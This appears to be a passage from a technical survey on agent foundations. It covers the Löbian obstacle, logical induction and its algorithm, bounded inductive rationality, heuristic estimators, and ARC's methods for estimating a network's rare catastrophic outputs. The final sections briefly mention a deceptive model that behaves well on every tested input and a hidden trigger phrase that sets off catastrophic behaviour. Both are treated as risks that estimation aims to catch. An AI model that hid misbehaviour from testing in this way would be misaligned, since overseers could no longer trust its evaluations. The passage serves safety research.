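A can read B's code and prove that B will act only if $T$ proves the action safe. Let $P$ be the claim that opening gate 3 next Tuesday is safe. A can show that if B opens the gate, then $T$ proves $P$, written $\Box P$. To conclude that opening it is safe, A needs $\Box P \rightarrow P$, and by Löb's theorem it can prove that only if it can prove $P$ itself. A could prove a few actions safe in advance, but B will meet situations that A has not foreseen and find proofs that A has not found. A therefore refuses to start B, even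 though B would follow the same rule as A. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also prevents A from trusting its own future decisions.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why accepting a proof of $\Box P$ as sufficient doesn't solve the problem. B, following the same relaxed rule, might act on a proof of $P$, of $\Box P$, of $\Box\Box P$ and so on. A would know that one of these infinitely many sentences was true, but couldn't straightforwardly infer any particular one.

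This obstacle matters for an AI system that has to justify its own successors without people or a fixed checker to verify them. People who verify an AI system from outside don't face it, because they can assume that the axioms are true. The gatekeeper in the guaranteed safe AI proposal can also avoid it if people keep the same checker in place and it checks every action.

### Workarounds and what they cost

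Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered giving the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, let $T_1$ add axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent using $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_9$, but the chain ends after ten generations. A designer could start at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ instead, and the difference between one level and the next would hardly matter for a task like operating a dam. Still, this is a strange model of self-improvement because the agents have to accept less mathematics as they become more capable.

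They also described an endless descending sequence of theories in which each one trusts the next. This lets the chain continue forever, but it runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to repair a gate, with no deadline. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that the repair eventually happens, and it trusts tomorrow's theory, so it can prove that waiting until tomorrow is acceptable. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever repairs the gate, even though the theories are consistent and each one proves that somebody will.

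Fallenstein and Soares used the term Vingean reflection for an agent's reasoning about a successor whose exact moves it can't predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises the two failures they analysed. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, and agents that trust them without a reason tend to put tasks off forever.

A partial solution from the same line of research, called parametric polymorphism, weakens the trust slightly. In a simplified version, $T$ has an extra symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number, and for every formula $\varphi$ it has the axiom

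$$\kappa > 0 \ \rightarrow\ \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

If $T$ proves a statement about $\kappa$, an agent may rely on the same statement about $\kappa - 1$. The axioms that allow this are consistent. They require nothing if $\kappa$ is 0. If $\kappa$ is 1, they require only that $T$'s theorems hold when $\kappa$ is 0, which they do. The same argument then works for each larger whole number in turn.

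Now suppose the agents at the dam act only on a proof that the valley will stay dry for the next $\kappa$ days. Suppose also that starting B takes a day, and that A can prove the valley will stay dry that day. After that, B acts only on a proof covering $\kappa$ days, from which A can infer $\kappa - 1$ dry days. Adding the first day gives $\kappa$, so A can start B. B can later start its own copy using the same theory and standard.

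The drawback is that the goal has to include a countdown. If the goal is to repair the gate someday, and B proves that this will happen, A can conclude only that it will happen if $\kappa > 0$. Each further generation raises the number that $\kappa$ must exceed, so the first agent again has to limit the number of generations in advance.

### From proof to probability

Even where these methods work, they apply only to simple ways of making decisions. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results cover agents that aim for a threshold of acceptability. An agent at the dam could ask whether a successor is provably safe, but it couldn't choose the better of two imperfect successors, because that requires weighing how likely each one is to succeed.

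Agents that reason probabilistically can also avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, a point that Demski and colleagues say Stuart Armstrong made in 2013. An agent can be 99.9% confident that its copy's proofs are correct without having $\Box P \rightarrow P$ as a theorem, so Löb's argument does not apply. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind in 2025 for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes.

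An agent also needs sensible beliefs about its own probabilities, and Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that these can be almost exact. A reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.7 can be certain that the figure lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a partial way round the obstacle, and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Christiano and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist but gave no algorithm to compute them. Logical induction supplied one three years later, along with a form of trust in the reasoner's own future beliefs.

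With this kind of trust, small doubts about each successor add up over a long chain. That accumulating risk made proofs attractive for self-modifying systems in the first place.

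## The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

An agent that trusts a successor because its proofs are probably correct needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Standard probability theory cannot provide one, because a reasoner who obeys its laws is already certain of every theorem. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues address it by weakening philosophers' long-standing argument for obeying those laws.

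### From Dutch books to slow bookmakers

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) based that argument on betting. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 1/3. She should then be willing to sell two tickets for 33 cents each, one that pays a dollar on heads and one that pays a dollar on tails. A bookmaker who buys both pays 66 cents and collects a dollar however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that, under certain assumptions, people are safe from Dutch books if and only if their probabilities obey the standard laws.

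The argument sets too strict a standard when applied to mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and someone who hasn't computed it gives that claim a probability of 10%. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can pay her 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, knowing that it will pay out. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that his customer doesn't, so only a customer who knew every theorem would be safe. Eells called for a weaker standard, as Ian Hacking had in 1967.

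Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book criterion in two ways. First, the bookmaker must find the bets in polynomial time, an idea they trace partly to Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that any account of logical uncertainty has to deal with computational complexity. Second, the reasoner may lose some money, and she fails only if a bookmaker can win an unlimited amount from her while risking a limited amount.

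### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

To make this exact, Garrabrant and colleagues start with a market, a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots$, one for each day. The number $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, between 0 and 1, is the price in dollars on day $n$ of a share in the sentence $\varphi$. The share is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a probability of 75% that day, and she has to buy and sell at the prices she lists.

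Writing the prices down each day separates what she believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count to tell whether a written-out sum of fifteen 1s is even.

The reasoner learns from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \cdots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by day $n$. The process could be a growing database of machine-checked theorems, such as the Mathlib library that Lean users contribute to. In the paper's standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

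A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and "if". A plausible world can still contradict arithmetic. Let $E$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and $O$ the claim that it is odd. Until the deductive process releases something that connects the two, there is a plausible world in which both are true. Once it releases "not both $E$ and $O$", no such world is plausible. The definition is this permissive because the reasoner must be able to tell which worlds are plausible. A computer can check the rules for "and" and "not" with a truth table, but no algorithm can always determine whether an assignment contradicts some theorem of arithmetic that nobody has proved yet.

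### What a trade is worth

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies $T_1, T_2, \dots$, one for each day. The strategy for day $n$ turns the prices through day $n$ into orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out $T_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. This time limit grows each day, but the hardest theorems may still take far longer to prove.

Suppose that on some day a share of $\varphi$ costs 40 cents and a share of $\psi$ costs 30 cents, and that a trader buys three shares of $\varphi$ and sells two of $\psi$. The trade costs

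$$3 \times 40 - 2 \times 30 = 60 \text{ cents.}$$

The trader need not own any shares of $\psi$ to sell them, but it then owes a dollar on each if $\psi$ is true. What the trade is worth, after subtracting its cost, depends on the world:

| $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | Net value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 2.40 |
| True | True | 0.40 |
| False | False | −0.60 |
| False | True | −2.60 |

Every trade is worth zero at the day's prices. Traders gain when prices change or when the deductive process rules out the worlds in which they lose. For example, if the process releases "if $\psi$ then $\varphi$", the last row disappears and the trader can lose at most 60 cents.

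### Exploitation and the criterion

To judge a trader, add up all its trades to date and work out what they are worth in each world that is plausible that day. Doing this for every day gives the set

$$\Big\{\ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \ :\ n \ge 1,\ \ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n\ \Big\},$$

where $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ is the net value of the trades in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a limit to how much it could ever have lost, but no limit to how much it might have gained.

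Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader is therefore up $5 on day 10 and gains another 50 cents each day after that, so it exploits the market.

Now suppose the trader does the same with a sentence that the theory never proves or refutes. After $n$ days it is up $n/2$ dollars in some plausible worlds and down $n/2$ dollars in others. This doesn't count as exploitation because the trader's possible losses, like its possible gains, have no limit.

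A trader can also exploit the market by buying only sentences that the process never settles. Suppose the theory proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither one separately. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the process releases "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat this forever.

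The logical induction criterion can now be stated in full:

> A market satisfies the criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor. The criterion is harder to meet because it counts a trader's gain in any one plausible world, even if that world later turns out to be impossible. But it allows an inductor to lose any finite amount, so the inductor can be badly wrong on any particular day.

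Polynomial time is a convenient choice here but not an essential one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same construction works with, for example, only linear-time traders. The result would be quicker to compute but would miss more patterns.

"Logical Induction" supports the criterion mainly by proving what follows from it. The paper lists 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. The algorithm was designed to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that ten more follow, including consistent beliefs in the limit and a form of trust in its own future beliefs. This is decent evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, although several of the ten hold only in the long run.

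No algorithm could have all 17 properties. For example, Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a claim about every number should approach certainty as she confirms it for more and more numbers, and eventually for all of them. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

Traders see today's prices before they trade, and the algorithm sets those prices by computing what the traders will do. This circularity causes problems with sentences about the market itself. Gödel's encoding, also used in the proof of Löb's theorem, gives a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents.

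$\chi$ is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Its shares are worth a dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise therefore profits at every possible price, so the reasoner cannot choose a price that avoids losing money to this trader.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this trader by requiring the number of shares in an order to be a continuous function of the prices. Traders must build their orders from prices and fixed fractions, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order smoothly in between, trading nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders can see prices only to a limited precision, which each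 trader can choose.

This is enough to deal with the paradox. Take one such sentence for each day, so that $\chi_n$ is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor over a theory able to describe computations,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = 0.5.$$

In rough outline, if the price on day $n$ were below 49 cents for infinitely many $n$, a trader could exploit the market. The sentences for those days would all be true, and the deductive process would eventually confirm each one, since anyone can recompute that day's prices. The trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until it paid out, and then buy another. It would never risk more than 49 cents at once and would gain at least 51 cents each time. It can obey the continuity rule by tapering off its purchases just above 49 cents. If the price were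 above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader could do the same by selling.

The same theorem holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 80%, the prices approach 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks what probability you give the claim "You will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and you should expect the claim to be false, but if you become confident that you won't, it falls below 80% and you should expect the claim to be true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read your probability as below it. For an inductor, this means no efficient trader can find a profitable bias in the price, even though each sentence is definitely true or false once the day's price is known.

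A market needs some restriction like this to have accurate beliefs about its own prices, but the restriction need not be this exact form of continuity. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest hiding the prices from traders and letting them draw random samples instead, so that a sentence priced at 80 cents comes up "true" 80% of the time.

### MarketMaker

The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker takes a single trading strategy and finds prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

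Start with a strategy that trades one sentence, and let $T(p)$ be the number of shares it buys at price $p$, with negative numbers for sales. Define

$$f(p) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big).$$

The function $f$ adds the number of shares the trader wants to buy to the price, or subtracts the number the trader wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Since $T$ is continuous, so is $f$, and it maps every price between 0 and 1 to a price in the same range. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, $f$ must therefore leave at least one price unchanged. MarketMaker looks for such a price.

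Suppose a trader demands $0.7 - p$ shares at price $p$, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. Then

$$p + T(p) = p + (0.7 - p) = 0.7$$

for every $p$. The only price that $f$ leaves unchanged is 0.7, and at that price the trader demands nothing. MarketMaker has found the price that this trader considers fair, so no trade takes place.

If a trader buys one share whatever the price, then $p + T(p) = p + 1$, which $f$ caps at 1, so MarketMaker sets the price to a dollar. The trader then pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. Similarly, if a trader always sells, MarketMaker sets the price to 0, and the trader gives its shares away.

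Without continuity, $f$ may leave no price unchanged. This happens with the forbidden trader, which buys one share below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, because $f$ then sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0.

With several sentences, MarketMaker applies the same adjustment to all the prices at once, and Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point. One of the paper's example traders compares the price $p$ of $\varphi$ with the price $q$ of "not not $\varphi$", which means the same thing. It buys $q - p$ shares of the first and $p - q$ shares of the second, so it buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The adjusted prices are $p + (q - p) = q$ and $q + (p - q) = p$. The adjustment swaps the two prices, so it leaves them unchanged only if they are equal. The trader thus forces the market to price the two sentences equally, without betting on whether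 $\varphi$ is true.

At a fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0. Therefore, in any world $\mathbb{W}$, where $\mathbb{W}(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if not,

$$\big(\mathbb{W}(\varphi) - p\big) \cdot T(p) \le 0.$$

The left side is the trader's gain on $\varphi$. Since it is never positive for any sentence, the trader can't gain overall in any world.

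Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't say where, and the exact prices may not even be fractions. MarketMaker therefore searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. It can check this because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter. With ten sentences, there are 1,024 combinations. Over all days, the trader's total gain stays below

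$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1 \text{ dollar.}$$

### Budgeter and TradingFirm

MarketMaker can prevent only one trader from exploiting the market, but the criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit it. The algorithm therefore combines all efficient traders into one. Simply adding their trades together would not work, because one trader's losses could outweigh another's gains, and the combined trader might then fail to exploit a market that one of its members could exploit.

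Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of $b$ dollars. Each day it calculates what the trader has left in every plausible world and scales down the day's trade so that the trader can't overspend in any of them. Suppose a trader with a budget of 5 dollars has already lost 3 dollars in its worst plausible world, which leaves 2. If its next trade would lose 8 dollars in that world, Budgeter cuts the trade to a quarter of its size, or less if another world requires it. If the trader's trades, before scaling, would have used up the whole budget in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all its trades from then on.

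Budgeter does not change a trader's trades if the trader's possible losses never reach $b$. A trader that exploits the market has bounded possible losses by definition, so it still exploits the market if its budget is large enough.

TradingFirm then combines the budgeted traders, which requires a list of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can always tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the standard solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, TradingFirm runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade. The resulting list contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

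The $k$th trader joins on day $k$. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every whole-number budget $b$ and multiplies that copy's trades by $2^{-k-b}$. Since each copy can lose at most $b$ dollars, the most that the whole firm can lose is

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b} \cdot b = 2 \text{ dollars.}$$

There are infinitely many budgets, but beyond a certain size Budgeter has nothing to cut, so TradingFirm can add up the remaining copies with a formula.

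If any one of these copies could exploit the market, so could the firm. Suppose the third trader, with a budget of 5 dollars, exploits it. The firm makes that trader's trades at $2^{-8}$, or 1/256, of their size. When the trader could be up a million dollars, the firm could be up about 3,900 dollars, minus at most 2 dollars for losses from the other copies' trades. The trader's possible gains are unlimited, so the firm's are too.

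### Why no efficient trader can exploit the result

Each day, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to write one combined strategy, and MarketMaker then sets that day's prices against it. The prices form a logical inductor, for the following reason:

1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.
2. Then TradingFirm exploits them too, so its possible gains have no limit.
3. But MarketMaker chose the prices so that TradingFirm's total gain stays below a dollar in every world.

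This is a contradiction, so no such trader exists. The proof works for any deductive process, which means the algorithm needs no built-in knowledge of arithmetic. When connected to a theorem prover, it receives only statements such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". It could learn about set theory in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if some sentences described pixels from a webcam, the algorithm would also learn patterns in the images.

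Proofs affect prices only through Budgeter. MarketMaker's guarantee covers every world, plausible or not, so it never uses the deductive process. Once the process releases $\varphi$, every plausible world makes $\varphi$ true. Traders that keep selling it for less than a dollar use up their budgets and drop out, while traders that buy it no longer risk anything and can carry on. The combined strategy shifts towards buying, and MarketMaker has to raise the price.

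The algorithm is an indirect way to learn that a theorem is true. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that how it updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and that a more principled account may be possible. The algorithm is also extremely slow, because each day it adds another trader and runs another brute-force search for prices.

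### Precursors

Besides the literature on Dutch books, Garrabrant and colleagues draw most heavily on two lines of work from 1964. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones and shifts weight towards those that predict well. This predictor can't be computed, but statisticians and engineers widely use the idea of combining many weighted experts. Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities assigned directly to logical sentences to be consistent. Logical induction applies Solomonoff's approach to assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

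Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's method has to predict all the observations, whereas a trader can correct a single kind of mistake and ignore almost everything else. The trader that compares $\varphi$ with "not not $\varphi$" is an example.

Abram Demski had already given a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities are consistent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues adopt his framework. The main advantage they claim over his method is that an inductor's beliefs can become reasonable long before a theorem prover finds the proofs. Also in 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a prediction market as a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

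One commenter has proposed defensive forecasting, a method Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 2000s, as a further precursor. In it, a forecaster faces a gambler whose bets vary continuously with the forecast, and chooses a probability at which the gambler cannot gain. The suggestion seems fair, because MarketMaker does much the same for many sentences at once.

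## Work that followed logical induction

The 2016 algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, but it is far too slow to use and doesn't choose actions. There are step-by-step guides for programmers, but nobody seems to have published a practical implementation, a much faster version or a machine-checked formalisation of the theory. AI systems have formalised much harder mathematics in Lean, so difficulty is unlikely to be the reason the theory hasn't been formalised. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the original theory as an answer to logical uncertainty.

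Researchers have made more progress on related problems: how an agent should choose when it can't work out the consequences of its options, how to estimate a quantity from arguments weaker than proof, and how to act in a world too complex to model.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that the obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor, taking the action with the highest expected reward under its probabilities, fails because the agent needs to know what would follow from actions it never takes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid claims about untaken actions and judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

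One of their examples shows why. An agent can take either 50 cents or a box. The box holds a dollar if the agent's program takes the 50 cents, and is empty otherwise. An agent that knows every consequence of its own code knows which option it will take. If it will take the 50 cents, the box holds a dollar and is the better choice. If it will take the box, the box is empty and the 50 cents is the better choice. So no agent can both know all this and choose the better option.

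In their theory, the agent faces a new set of options each round, picks one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also states in advance an estimate $e_t$ of that reward. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that recommends an option each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round where $h_t > e_t$. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

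- **It does not overestimate.** The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is at most zero in the limit.
- **It has grounds for its rejections.** If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set $M$ of rounds. As $T$ runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit:

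$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t) \ \to\ -\infty.$$

Suppose the agent faces the box problem every round. One hypothesis always recommends the 50 cents and promises 0.5. Taking the 50 cents earns exactly that, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn at least 0.5 on average. The box is always empty when the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the 50 cents in almost every round.

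The same reasoning applies to bets on distant binary digits of π. Suppose an agent can take either 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays the value of the digit, 0 or 1. Suppose also that a hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, which is more than it promised. The agent therefore learns to take the bet without computing the digits.

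To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$.

Over time, these allowances add up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have been too poor to bid what it promised, so it must have lost all that money in earlier tests. The total paid to all hypotheses grows slowly, reaching only about 24 after a million rounds. Bidders can spend only money they have, so by then the agent's estimates can't have exceeded its rewards by more than about 0.00002 per round on average.

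The main theorem is that this construction works for any sequence of decisions. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Outside trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the limit itself, so this bound can barely be improved. The guarantee is much better than the 2016 algorithm's, although an agent whose running time grows very slowly must also be very slow to consider new hypotheses.

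Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a BRIA's average reward will eventually match whatever an easily identified option guarantees. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each tries only to get the best reward in the current round. But the theorem allows almost any outcome in which both do better than they could guarantee alone, so it does not imply that they will cooperate.

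The theory lacks the inductor's consistent probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified version could restore them. The requirement to test hypotheses is a bigger drawback for safety. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for opening every gate of a dam at once, the agent eventually has to try it. The criterion concerns only long-run averages, so an agent that caused a single disaster could still meet it.

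### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on estimating quantities instead of choosing actions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians. When they know of no connection between two quantities $X$ and $Y$, they guess by default that the average of $XY$ is the average of $X$ times the average of $Y$. The paper calls this the presumption of independence.

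Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, shows how the presumption works. Let $a$ be at least as large as $b$. The sum $a^n + b^n$ then lies above $a^n$ and no higher than $2a^n$, a range that contains $a^n$ whole numbers. About $(\sqrt[n]{2} - 1)a$ of these are $n$th powers. If they fell at random in the range, each of the $a$ possible sums would have the same small chance of matching one, and the expected number of solutions for that $a$ would be about

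$$a \times \frac{(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{2}-1}{a^{\,n-2}}.$$

For $n = 4$ this is about $0.19/a^2$, and the total over all $a$ is finite. For $a$ below 6, the range contains no fourth powers. After allowing for this rounding, Christiano and colleagues estimated the chance of any solution at 2.8%.

They then revise the figure as they notice more. When $a = 6$, the only fourth power in the range is $7^4$, and $7^4 - 6^4 = 1105$ is not a fourth power, so the estimate falls to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another, so they need only consider solutions without common factors, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers also cluster near the bottom of the range and leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which together raise the estimate to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases then leaves them about 99.99% confident that there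 are no solutions.

For $n = 3$ the formula gives about $0.26/a$, so the total grows without limit. The estimate predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million and infinitely many overall, but none exist. The presumption fails because the possible solutions are not independent. A known formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore no large ones, and the estimated chance of a solution drops from 100% to zero.

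The original estimate of 100% allowed for bad luck but not for a connection nobody had noticed. If engineers use such estimates for safety, a risk may look tiny only because they have missed a connection. Still, the method often works where no proof is known. Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions in positive integers, while the same kind of counting predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong, and Roger Frye found the smallest solution, in which $d$ is 422,481.

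### From number theory to an estimator

Christiano and colleagues want to formalize heuristic arguments, as formal logic formalized proofs. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, which new arguments can change. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and it should accept anything that has been proved. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

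A heuristic estimator should respond to an argument itself, such as the counting argument for fourth powers. Engineers would need this when judging a network whose worst failure has never happened. Showing a logical inductor the same argument would not by itself change its probability. It could learn to trust such arguments only after seeing many of them lead to accurate predictions.

### Estimating a network's rare outputs

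The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a hypothetical example of such a failure. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while seeing one catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$.

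The saving depends entirely on the analysis. If a single trigger phrase made all three conditions hold at once, the true risk could be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants estimates to be based on an explanation of the network's structure. It expects these explanations to be in a formal language, possibly as long and as unreadable to people as the network itself.

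Its researchers call an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and an initial argument suggests that its average output is zero. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, because the tests change the estimates for only those 100 inputs. Raising it further would require an argument from the network's weights. This caution is useful against a deceptive model, which might behave well on every tested input.

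The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The researchers hope it would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods on small transformers. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated to rare outputs. Another, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for the search. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better, which is some evidence against relying on the internal scores alone. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between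 $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. The paper also introduces a new way to score estimates of such small probabilities.

### Results on untrained networks

The strongest results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which alternate multiplication by weights with a simple non-linear step. Its method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate that network's average output over random inputs, without running the network on any inputs.

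Their algorithm passes a summary of the probability distribution from layer to layer. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives the unit's average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, without sampling. Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow exact bell curves and the units are correlated. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, which start with means and covariances and continue with finer corrections to the bell curve. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order, much as, under the presumption of independence, one ignores connections that nobody has pointed out.

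Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth whose non-linear steps are polynomials, the best version of the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the target error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

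They also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, the algorithm had a typical error below 30% using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing such an output. The algorithm outperformed every method they compared it with for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. This supports the claim that analysing weights can reveal risks that sampling misses, but the result is for random networks, which nobody would deploy.

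### The obstacle of training

Training can create the kind of connection that the algorithm ignores. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. The center does not expect the method for random networks to work there, because training might make the neglected cumulants the largest.

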